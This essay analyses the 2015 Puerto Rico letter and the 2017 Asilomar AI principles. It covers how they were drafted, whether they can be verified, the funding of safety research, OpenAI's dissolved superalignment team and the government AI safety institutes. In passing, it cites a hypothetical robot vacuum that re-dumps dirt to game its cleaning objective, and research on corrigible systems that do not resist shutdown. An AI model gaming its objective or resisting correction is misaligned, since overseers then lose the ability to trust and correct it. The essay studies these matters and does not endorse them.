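# The 2015 Puerto Rico Letter and the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles as Plans for Cooperation

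## The two documents and how they were written

The Puerto Rico letter and the Asilomar AI principles are public statements on the development of artificial intelligence (AI), the first from January 2015 and the second from January 2017. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, convened the meetings that produced them and still hosts both texts. The letter, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", is a four-paragraph appeal for more research on making AI robust and beneficial. The principles are 23 numbered norms for the people who study, build and govern AI. They go much further than the letter, covering cooperation on safety standards and broad sharing of the wealth AI creates. Under the last principle, superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly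 every intellectual task, should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity.

Many people who ran the field's leading companies then, or who run them now, attended the meetings or signed the texts. Both texts are soft law, meaning publicly stated norms that no court or regulator enforces. People signed as individuals and did not commit their employers.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The first meeting ran in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives its purpose as finding research directions that would increase the benefits of AI and avoid the pitfalls. The caption of the group photograph names about eighty people. People from industry attended the event and helped to organize it. The scientific committee included all three founders of DeepMind, the London lab that Google had bought a year earlier: Demis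 Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Its other members included Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and academics such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who is FLI's president. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of FLI, helped to pay for the meeting.

The organizers wanted candour, so they admitted no journalists and imposed what they called Chatham House rules. The usual rule lets people repeat what they heard as long as they do not say who said it, but FLI's version barred them from passing on another person's talk or remarks without permission. The programme and many of the slides are public, however. There were sessions on the economy, on the prospects for human-level AI, on law and ethics, and on the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems keep improving AI systems until they leave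 people far behind. This last subject, the most speculative in the field, got as much time as the labour market. Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom both spoke in that session.

Very little of this reached the letter. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), opens with two decades of progress in areas such as speech recognition, translation and driverless cars. The signatories then describe "a virtuous cycle" in which, once a technique leaves the laboratory and earns money, even a small improvement in performance is worth a great deal, and the prospect of that money draws more investment into research. This is the closest the letter comes to discussing competition, and the signatories plainly regard the cycle as a good thing.

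The request comes in the third paragraph of the Puerto Rico letter. The signatories recommend "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial", and explain the two adjectives by saying that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." The letter has no clause on racing, and nobody who signed it undertook to share results, slow down, admit inspectors or spend any particular sum. It is a research agenda with many signatories, and it contains little that a company could later be accused of breaking.

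The agenda itself was an attachment. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, set it out as an article under the same title as the letter, which has confused citations ever since. Two members of FLI's organizing team, Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah, contributed much of the first version, and Hassabis and Horvitz were among those who commented on it. The short-term half covers economics (which jobs go first, and what policy could do about it), law and ethics (who pays when a driverless car kills someone) and computer science. For the computer science it uses four headings:

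- Verification asks whether a system provably meets its formal specification.
- Validity asks whether a system that meets its specification might behave badly anyway. The authors' example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which empties its own container and cleans up the same dirt again and again.
- Security concerns manipulation by outsiders.
- Control asks whether people can still correct a system after it has started to operate.

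The long-term half applies the same four headings to systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. One of the stranger problems is how to verify a system that rewrites itself many times. Gödel's incompleteness theorem blocks the obvious method, because a formal system cannot straightforwardly prove that another system as strong as itself is reliable. Under the heading of control, Russell and colleagues call for work on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist when people try to switch them off or give them a new purpose. They compare funding such work early to buying home insurance, arguing that the chance of very capable AI need not be high, only too large to neglect. They also reject the label "anti-AI", which some people had already applied to their agenda.

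Two items on this agenda reappear in 2017 as directives. In the 2015 article, autonomous weapons raise open questions, such as whether anyone can define autonomy precisely enough for a ban and then enforce it, and self-improving systems are a problem for logicians. In the Asilomar principles, both are things that people should avoid or must control.

The prominent signatories were a varied group. DeepMind's three founders and Musk signed, as did Ilya Sutskever, then a Google researcher, some months before he co-founded OpenAI. So did the three scientists whose work on neural networks underlies the present generation of AI, Geoffrey Hinton, then at Toronto and Google, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, is listed near the bottom as Jen-Hsun Huang. Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Huang are all missing from the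 caption of the conference photograph, so people could evidently sign without attending. The signatories also disagreed about the danger. LeCun, who has long dismissed fears of runaway AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has spent his career spreading them, both signed the letter's call for more research.

### Asilomar, January 2017

FLI held the sequel at the Asilomar conference grounds on the Californian coast, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree limits on experiments with recombinant DNA. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) reports that the event began with a two-day workshop for researchers with FLI grants, and that the main conference ran from the evening of Thursday 5 January to lunchtime on Sunday 8 January. The grant programme had followed a $10 million gift from Musk. IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director took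 part, puts the number of participants at 150.

By this time OpenAI existed, and its delegation included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Sutskever. Altman sat on a panel about AI and law, and Amodei, who later left to lead Anthropic, sat on one about the technical research agenda. Hassabis and Legg both gave talks for DeepMind. Larry Page and Eric Schmidt came from Google's parent company, and LeCun came from Facebook. The meeting was less closed than the first one because FLI filmed the talks and posted the ones whose speakers agreed.

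The organizers began drafting the Asilomar principles long before the conference. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they started with published reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, and compiled a long list of the reports' views on how people should manage the technology. They looked for overlaps and reduced the list to a set of draft principles. They then surveyed the attendees at length, asked for improvements and additions, and revised the draft heavily in response.

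Small breakout groups at the conference discussed the revised list. They wrote several new principles, reworded old ones, and in several cases produced competing versions of the same principle. The organizers then surveyed everyone present on every version of each principle. The final list included only the 23 principles that at least 90% of the participants supported.

The approval threshold shaped the text. If all 150 participants answered, sixteen could block a principle. The attendees included staff from most of the large AI companies, academics who thought superintelligence a distraction, and others who thought it might kill everyone. Any wording that seriously bothered one of these camps would probably have failed. This is an inference from the rule, since FLI's account gives no tally for individual principles and does not print the rejected versions. A procedure like this favours principles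 that hardly anybody objects to, and people usually object to principles that would require them to give something up.

Scott Alexander attended the meeting and described it a month later in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He thought most of the candidate principles were "generic platitudes" and found it hilarious to watch a roomful of brilliant people argue over them. At his own table, a Harvard philosophy professor explained the moral reasoning behind each proposal and steered the group to an agreed answer. Friends at other tables told him that some people rolled their eyes at the whole project and others became deeply invested in it. His girlfriend reported that some tables nearly came to blows.

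Alexander was more interested in how the conference raised the standing of safety research, and called it in part a "coming-out party" for the subject. One of the best-received talks was about "breaking the taboo", and included the story of a postdoc who hid his study of AI safety from his professor, then discovered that the professor was secretly studying it too. Alexander thought the organizers had surrounded an afternoon on superintelligence with respectable topics, such as automation and biased algorithms, so that eminent researchers could come without embarrassment. The timetable supports his view, since economics filled Friday afternoon, superintelligence Saturday afternoon, and law and policy Sunday morning. Sceptics did come, and heard people they respected applauded for taking the risks seriously.

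Alexander thought this worked extremely well. He also found it odd that the meeting made it common knowledge that everybody valued alignment research, in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". He is one witness, sympathetic to the cause and writing partly to be funny, but his remark fits a text that passed with over 90% support.

FLI printed comments from two signatories who read principle 19, a warning against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, differently. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with it but was bothered by what he saw as an implied claim that superhuman AI was close, which he considered a distraction from job loss and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took it as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as it possibly can, and to prepare for that.

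### What the principles say

FLI sorts the principles into three groups: research issues (1 to 5), ethics and values (6 to 18) and longer-term issues (19 to 23). The nine that relate most directly to cooperation among companies and states are quoted below from the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017).

- Research Funding (2): "Investments in AI should be accompanied by funding for research on ensuring its beneficial ...", with the addition "including thorny questions in computer science, economics, law, ethics, and social studies". Four sample questions follow, on systems that neither malfunction nor fall to hackers, on people's income and purpose under automation, on reform of the law, and on the values and the legal status that AI should have.
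- Science-Policy Link (3): "There should be constructive and healthy exchange between AI researchers and policy-makers."
- Research Culture (4): "A culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency", in the agreed wording, "should be fostered among researchers and developers of AI."
- Race Avoidance (5): "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."
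- Shared Benefit (14): "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible."
- Shared Prosperity (15): "The economic prosperity created by AI should be shared broadly ..."
- AI Arms Race (18): "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided."
- Recursive Self-Improvement (22): "AI systems designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate", if they do so "in a manner that could lead to rapidly increasing quality or quantity", then "must be subject to strict safety and control measures."
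- Common Good (23): "Superintelligence should only be developed in the service of widely shared ethical ideals," runs the first half, "and for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization."

Two of the Asilomar principles have slightly misleading titles. "AI Arms Race" covers only lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack human targets without a person deciding on each attack. Companies competing to build the most capable model fall under "Race Avoidance", which is limited to cooperation against cutting corners on safety. Two labs could race as fast as possible and still comply, provided that neither skimped on safety.

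Of the other fourteen principles, the first sets the goal of research as beneficial intelligence rather than undirected intelligence. In the middle group, principle 6 calls for systems that stay safe and secure for as long as they operate. Principles 7 and 8 cover transparency. People should be able to find out why a system caused harm, and a competent human should be able to audit any part it plays in a court's decision. Principle 9 gives designers and builders a share of moral responsibility for how others use their systems. Principles 10 and 11 call for AI that fits human values, dignity and rights, and 12 and 13 protect personal data and liberty. Under principle 16, humans choose whether to hand decisions to machines, and under 17, those who control very advanced AI should strengthen a society's civic processes and not subvert them. In the last group, principle 19 warns against strong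 assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Principle 20 states that advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth and should be handled with corresponding care, and 21 calls for efforts against catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact.

The Asilomar Principles use "should" almost throughout, and "must" in only three places: the limits on applying AI to personal data (Principle 13), planning against catastrophic risk (21) and self-improving systems (22).

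Bill Hibbard, who had been in Puerto Rico and signed the letter, objected within weeks that Asilomar principles 7 and 8 were much too narrow. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017), he argued that a technology able to transform life on Earth, a possibility principles 19 and 20 allow for, will act in ways too complex and subtle for people to notice. The explanations of accidents and court decisions that principles 7 and 8 call for would therefore leave most of the problem unaddressed. He wanted openness about what advanced systems are for and how they work.

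The organizers wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) that they hoped the principles would provide material for discussion and "aspirational goals". They did not present the list as a contract or a code of conduct, and they set up no body to oversee it.

### Dates, counts and names

The dates on FLI's pages for the two documents are unreliable. The Puerto Rico letter came out in January 2015, but its page is dated 28 October 2015. *AI Magazine* reprinted the letter that December as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz and colleagues, 2015), listing the first ten signatories as authors. The page for the Asilomar principles is dated 11 August 2017, but the newsletter of 2 February that year already invited readers to join thousands of signatories, and Hibbard had published his objection the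 day before.

The signature totals also need care, because the Puerto Rico page gives two. The counter at the top shows 11,251, while the text further down says "over 8,000". The lower figure is probably out of date, since it also appears in the article by Russell and colleagues, which *AI Magazine* first published at the end of 2015. FLI says that it puts every published signature through an email check, spam and duplicate filters and a staff review, and that it has confirmed some of them by direct contact or from a public declaration.

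The Asilomar count grew more slowly. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported more than 800 signatories at an early stage. The principles' web page now gives two totals. A counter shows 5,720, while a sentence lower down lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others, or 3,542 in all. The smaller total must predate August 2018, when the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) put the number above 3,800. The larger total matches a later legislative resolution, the State of California's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), which counts 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others. The best figures are therefore about 11,250 signatories for the letter and 5,720 for the principles, and most of the 5,720 were not AI researchers.

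FLI's 2018 announcement lists Hassabis of DeepMind, Jeff Dean of Google, Tom Gruber of Apple, Musk, Bengio and Russell among the signatories of the principles. FLI also claims endorsements from research leaders at Facebook and OpenAI but does not name them. Altman, Amodei and Sutskever all attended Asilomar, but the announcement does not establish whether any of them signed.

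## What would count as keeping a principle

To check whether someone kept a commitment, an outsider needs to know who must act, what they must do, when the duty applies, who verifies that they did it, and what happens if they did not. Most of the Asilomar principles leave out most of this information, which limits how far anyone can fairly judge whether they have been kept.

### Five questions

The last two questions have a basis in political theory. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and borrows a definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. On this definition, outsiders must be able to see what a party did, and a competent body must be able both to make the party justify it and to impose consequences. The other three questions come first because without an actor, an action and an occasion, there is nothing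 definite to verify.

American rules for medical devices that use AI answer all five questions. The manufacturer must show that a device is safe and effective before selling it. The Food and Drug Administration reviews the evidence and can recall the device or withdraw its authorization. Rost rates accountability under these rules as strong, and describes AI companies' voluntary commitments as the weakest of the six institutional designs.

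The White House obtained eight such commitments from fifteen AI companies in 2023, and Apple joined a year later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found that the wording gave no way to decide whether a company had done enough, so they had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two people scoring the companies independently still agreed on only about three quarters of the 480 judgements, largely because commitments such as "empowering trust and safety teams" were so ambiguous.

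It is easy to overlook when a duty applies. The White House commitments of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that stayed just behind the leaders would never have had to do anything. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. The safety frameworks that labs have published since then set out the tests and safeguards a model needs as its capabilities grow. They use a better rule, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the "if-then commitment". If a model reaches a set level of capability, the lab must respond in a specified way.

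A clear penalty for breaking a principle can be useless if it is unclear what counts as breaking it. California's law SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. But in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that the law leaves it unclear what counts as a violation, and that most of the twelve frameworks they studied hedge important actions with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate".

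### Principles 5, 15, 18 and 23

Four of the Asilomar principles do as follows on the five questions.

| Principle | Who must act? | What must they do? | When? | Who verifies? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race Avoidance (5) | "Teams developing AI systems" | Cooperate to avoid cutting corners on unnamed safety standards | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Shared Prosperity (15) | No answer | Share prosperity "broadly", with no amount or method | No answer | No answer | No answer |
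| AI Arms Race (18) | No answer | Avoid an arms race, with no specific act forbidden | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Common Good (23) | No answer, though developers are the obvious candidates | Develop superintelligence only for shared ideals and everyone's benefit | On developing superintelligence, with no threshold | No answer | No answer |

The organizers never filled in the last two columns for any principle. The technology site Gizmodo reported in 2017 that the list had no provision for enforcement or updating and that developers could violate it without consequences.

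Principle 5 does best because it specifies both an actor and an action. Its weak point is the term "safety standards". Gizmodo observed that AI research had no formal ones at the time, and it is hard to show that a team has cut corners on standards nobody has written. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), an article for FLI, quotes the AI professor Susan Craw, who expected the principle to be difficult to police "except, I suppose, by people accepting the principle."

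The Shared Prosperity principle does not specify who should act. Governments could share the wealth through taxes, or companies could do it through low prices or gifts, and both would fit the wording equally well. The principle also includes no way to separate the prosperity that AI creates from the rest of the economy's growth.

Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, made the best criticism of principle 18. In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, he said that it "doesn't seem to have any operational form". An arms race takes two sides, so it is hard to say which one is at fault. Weld expected each side to deny that it was racing, keep making its weapons more accurate, and tell the other side to relax.

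Principle 23 is hard to check, although the word "only" makes it look stricter. It restricts the purposes for which somebody may develop superintelligence, and outsiders can observe conduct much more easily than purposes. It also doesn't specify the "widely shared ethical ideals" that superintelligence should serve. The philosopher Patrick Lin, who signed, told Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*, that without a common set of values somebody would have to judge whose ethics to follow, and everyone would nominate their own. Susan Schneider, another philosopher at the conference, explained in Conn (2017), *Susan Schneider Interview*, why the drafters could not simply list the ideals: "If you add too much content you're never going to get shared ideals."

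### Goals and rules, people and companies

Principles 15 and 18 are goals, since each describes a state of the world that its supporters want. A rule of conduct requires or forbids particular actions by a particular party. Eighteen months after Asilomar, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) produced such a rule on the subject of principle 18, the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*. Signatories promise that they will "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons. The pledge does not provide for inspections or penalties, but a signatory that took a single contract to build such a weapon would break it, whatever anyone else was doing. In the press release, which Conn (2018) reproduced in *About the LAWS Pledge*, FLI's president Max Tegmark said he was excited to see AI leaders "shifting from talk to action".

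The pledge also lists organizations and individuals separately. Google DeepMind signed as an organization, and its founders Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman signed as individuals. Musk signed as head of SpaceX and Tesla and as a co-founder of OpenAI, but none of those companies signed. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, also signed, but Google as a whole did not.

The Asilomar principles have a list of researchers and a list of "other endorsers", but no separate list of companies. A researcher who signed made a personal commitment, which still applied after a change of jobs and did not bind the old employer. A company that acts against an Asilomar principle violates a norm that some of its people endorsed, but it does not break a promise, because the company itself never made one.

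### Five verdicts

Five verdicts cover the possible outcomes. The examples come from later, more specific promises because they make each verdict easier to understand.

- Kept: the party did what the commitment required. All sixteen companies that Wang and colleagues scored had reported on the capabilities of their models, as they had told the White House they would.
- Partly kept: some of the parties complied, or a party did some of what the commitment required. Twenty companies promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of them had not done so. For the group, the promise is partly kept.
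- Broken: the party's conduct contradicted the commitment. This is the verdict on the same Seoul promise for each of the eight companies taken singly.
- Dropped: the party abandoned the commitment, or left it out of a later text without announcing the change. A lab that deletes a safeguard from the new version of its framework and does not mention it has dropped the safeguard. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that weakened commitments without clear justification. They add that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat.
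- Untestable: the wording is too loose, or the public evidence too thin, to support any of the other verdicts. Anthropic was the only company whose documents showed Wang and colleagues a programme for detecting insider threats, meaning staff who might steal or leak a model. The other fifteen scored zero. But Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, and they accept that a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements quiet. A zero here means that nobody outside can tell.

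For the Asilomar principles, "broken" can only mean that a company's or government's conduct contradicted the wording, since neither had promised anything.

### Matching and causing

All five verdicts concern whether conduct matched a principle, not whether the principle caused the conduct, which is much harder to determine. The sixteen companies that reported their models' capabilities kept a promise to the White House, but Wang and colleagues note that market forces clearly reward such reports. A company selling a product will describe what it can do whether or not it has promised to.

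Comparing early and late signatories does not show whether the commitments changed companies' behavior either. The seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed in September scored 45%. The first group had longer to comply, but both groups had had more than fifteen months, so Wang and colleagues think it more likely that the first group's business practices already suited the commitments better.

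The United States had not signed the Ottawa Treaty against anti-personnel landmines, but Lin told Gizmodo that it abided by the treaty anyway because breaking such a strong norm would be politically damaging. If Lin is right, a norm can restrain a government that never signed up to it. But American compliance alone doesn't show this, since an army might also give up a weapon it no longer much needs. Better evidence that a norm changed conduct would be a burdensome change soon after signing that similar companies or states did not make, or internal records in which people gave the norm as their reason.

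A principle can also influence a lab that doesn't fully comply with it. The lab might test its models for longer because of the principle, but still test them too little.

### A hard case

Suppose a lab publishes careful safety tests with every model, but releases its models sooner than planned because rivals are close behind. Has it kept principle 5?

Speed alone does not breach the principle. If it did, AI companies might be unable to keep it, since Musk remarked in 2017, in a comment Conn quotes, that they "kind of have to race". Publishing its tests does not prove that a lab kept the principle either, since it can publish a thorough account of a hurried test. It is more useful to find out whether the lab gained speed by cutting back on safety work. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* presents an economic model of labs competing to build artificial general intelligence. In the model, splitting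 a fixed pool of resources among more labs shifts resources from safety to speed. Giving each lab more resources also brings the technology sooner, but whether that raises or lowers the danger depends on the number of labs. A real lab with a growing budget could both move faster and test more.

Suppose a lab normally tests a model for eight weeks. If it keeps the eight weeks, saves time elsewhere and shares its methods with other labs, it has kept the principle. If it cuts the tests to four weeks because a rival has announced a launch, and then publishes everything it found, it has partly kept the principle, because it has helped other teams but also cut a corner. If it publishes the results without saying how much time and staff the tests took, outsiders cannot tell these two cases apart, so they cannot test whether it kept the principle.

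The lab's own rules may not help, because Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. A lab with such a rule could loosen its safeguards after a rival did, and so do what principle 5 warns against while complying fully with its published framework. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist whom Conn also quotes, defined cutting corners on safety as putting one's private good before the public good. That is a reasonable account of what is wrong with it, but a poor test, because motives are harder to check than weeks of testing and a lab can always reply that the public would be worse off if a careless rival got there first.

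### One wording, several beliefs

The signatories' comments from 2017 suggest that their intentions could not fill the gaps in the wording, since people signed the same sentences for different reasons.

Weld said he was "a little bit torn" about signing. He disliked the wording of many principles, thought the list failed to put the important ones first, and noted that many would apply equally well to biotechnology or pesticides. He signed because he thought the spirit was right. He accepted principle 19, on assumptions about AI's upper limits, because he, like any scientist, opposed unjustified assumptions about anything. But he rejected the belief he saw behind it, that superhuman AI was close.

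Weld felt the same about principle 21, which calls for efforts against catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact. He asked, "How could I disagree?" but did not think existential risk from AI deserved much of anyone's time. He worried more about simple systems with a lot of power, such as the trading program that lost Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. Lin questioned the principle's use of the word "commensurate". If a disaster would affect everyone on Earth but has a 0.000001% chance of happening, its size can dominate the calculation, and people will reach different answers depending on whether they look at the probability, the damage or the product of the two.

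Two people could therefore both follow principle 21 faithfully even if one spent almost nothing on the risk of extinction and the other spent a great deal. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of the organizers, welcomed this sort of latitude. He told Gizmodo, of the goal of "beneficial intelligence" in principle 1, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways." A verdict has to rest on the words that everyone signed, and where two honest readings of those words lead to different verdicts, neither reader can claim to speak for the whole conference.

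### Whether to score aspirations at all

One objection is that this treats a statement of hopes as a contract. The organizers called the principles "aspirational goals", according to the February 2017 newsletter of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Toby Walsh, a signatory who also led FLI's 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons, called them "just a start" and "a work in progress" (quoted in Conn 2017, *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*). On this view, it is unfair to fault the drafters for omitting inspectors and penalties they never meant to include, and scoring such texts may discourage people from signing anything.

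But the organizers also offered the principles as a guide to conduct. The introduction on the Future of Life Institute's page refers to AI's continued development "guided by the following principles". The institute's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), addressed to the United Nations, went further and presented them as one of the earliest sets of "AI governance tools". It is therefore fair to ask whether anyone used the principles, even though they are not a contract and nobody owes damages if they went unused.

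The objection does weaken one of the verdicts. People can make honest progress towards a goal such as shared prosperity and still be far from reaching it, so falling short is not a breach. The fair test for such goals is whether companies and governments moved towards them, and "broken" fits only conduct that plainly moved away from them.

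## Safety research, openness and trust among researchers

The research that the Puerto Rico signatories wanted received its first funding on 15 January 2015, ten days after the conference ended. CSER (2015), a Cambridge University centre that studies threats to human survival, announced that day that Elon Musk had given $10 million for research grants, which FLI would administer. Most of the money was for technical work, and the rest was for economics, law, ethics and policy.

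Musk gave the letter as his reason for funding the research. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", and adding that he agreed with them. Few promises in this field have such direct evidence of an effect. But Musk already advised CSER and had spoken at the conference, so he might well have funded something similar without the letter.

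### What the 2015 grants paid for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) received nearly 300 applications and chose 37 teams. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, helped with the selection and added $1,186,000 because it decided there were more good proposals than the available money could fund. FLI first put the planned awards at about $7 million, but its later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, lists $6.5 million. FLI reserved another $4 million for the areas that turned out to be most promising.

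The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom for a policy research centre shared by Oxford and Cambridge. The other 36 grants averaged roughly $150,000 and ran for up to three years. Three teams studied how an AI system could learn what people want by watching them. Owain Evans worked on the problem that people procrastinate and contradict themselves, so a system that learns this way will misread them if it assumes they always choose well. Tom Dietterich wanted systems that recognize a situation their designers never anticipated, and then act cautiously and ask a human for help. Paul Christiano proposed training a system to do what its operator would have done if consulted, so that the operator would not have to approve every step.

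Other teams worked on human control of weapons, legal liability and the economic effects of AI. FLI also recommended $111,757 for teaching "specialized rationality skills" to AI researchers. The list of projects closely follows the agenda attached to the Puerto Rico letter, including its mixture of practical and speculative topics.

### Safety research against the rest of AI

In 2015, perhaps 30 to 50 people worked full-time on the most severe risks from AI. By 2025 there were about 1,100, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy and other non-technical work. These are rough estimates, based mainly on organizations' team pages and published work, and they are probably too low because they leave out people who spend only part of their time on safety research.

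The 2015 letter recommended "expanded research", and the field has grown more than twentyfold, so by that measure the signatories got what they asked for.

Principle 2 can be read as more demanding. It says that investments in AI "should be accompanied by" funding for research on beneficial use. Companies and governments have met this standard every year since 2017 if any amount of funding counts, but they have done badly if safety funding should grow along with investment. The number of technical safety researchers grew by about 21% a year, while the staff working on AI capabilities probably grew by 30 to 40%. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025.

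In March 2026, Olson estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people working on safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people. She compared the investment in their jobs to a rounding error.

Spending figures are less reliable than staff figures, because companies do not publish safety budgets and there is no agreement on what belongs in one. For example, work that stops a chatbot from insulting customers makes it safer but also easier to sell. Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory* estimates that $200 to $1,200 is spent on making AI more powerful for every dollar spent on making it safer. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put corporate investment in AI at $252 billion for 2024. Together, these figures imply safety spending of roughly $0.2 billion to $1.3 billion a year, a wide range that reflects how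 little people outside the companies know.

Governments have also started to fund safety research. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, reported that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. Their commitment to this one organization is more than twenty times Musk's gift.

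### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI made the most specific funding promise of any lab. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and promised the team 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" (the processing power used to train and run models) over four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team.

OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023. That amount was fixed, so its share of the total would have shrunk as the company bought more chips. News reports often shorten this to 20% of OpenAI's compute, which would have been a far larger promise.

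OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after it was formed, when both its leaders had left. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as the technology news site The Next Web recalled. That month Jeremy Kahn of Fortune reported, from about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received the promised compute and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute this. In theory it could still deliver, because the four years run until July 2027, but we count the promise as dropped because OpenAI disbanded the team that was supposed to receive the compute and never announced a replacement for the promise.

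Later safety teams at OpenAI were short-lived too. The AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024 when its leader resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team in February 2026 after 16 months. A report in August 2026 said OpenAI had also split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) includes OpenAI's denial, in which the company said it still had strong research leaders in each area, all reporting to its head of safety. Moving safety researchers into other teams doesn't necessarily reduce the work they do, but it makes that work harder to measure and a pledge like the one from 2023 harder to check.

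### Researchers and governments

When the Asilomar participants called for "constructive and healthy exchange" with policy-makers, governments had very few people who could test an advanced AI model. In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a public body that evaluates such models and studies their risks. Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea followed. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union met in San Francisco for the first meeting of an international network of these institutes. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before release.

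Researchers moved in and out of these institutes. Christiano, who held one of FLI's 2015 grants, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. Two of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had worked at the British one. Such movement is probably more useful than any number of formal consultations, because an official who has trained models can tell when a company's answer is evasive.

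Governments have since changed what the institutes are for. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and focused it on crime and national security. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained of "censorship and regulations" when he announced the change. The international network dropped "safety" from its name that December. Testing continued, and in 2026 British government testers reported an incident involving one of Anthropic's models.

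The European Union collects information from AI companies through a code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to The Next Web (2026), companies that sign the code must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. The report covers the company's tests and safeguards and any outside assessments. It must include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the work without relying on the company's summary. OpenAI has signed the whole code.

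Contact at the political level increased sharply in 2026. In September, Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also addressed the Council, and Bengio thought their speeches were very similar to his. In October, a new American federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, commissioned a report on AI risks and ordered work on a system for reporting incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

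The same article describes a less healthy kind of exchange. Leading the Future, a political fund set up to discourage AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. But by October 2026 it had gone a quarter without reporting a new donation, and funds that favour AI safety had become a major force in the congressional elections.

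### From published methods to withheld ones

OpenAI's founders wrote in December 2015 that they would strongly encourage their researchers to publish. Google's researchers went further in practice. In June 2017, five months after Asilomar, they published the design of the transformer, which any rival could then use. Nearly all of today's leading language models depend on this type of neural network.

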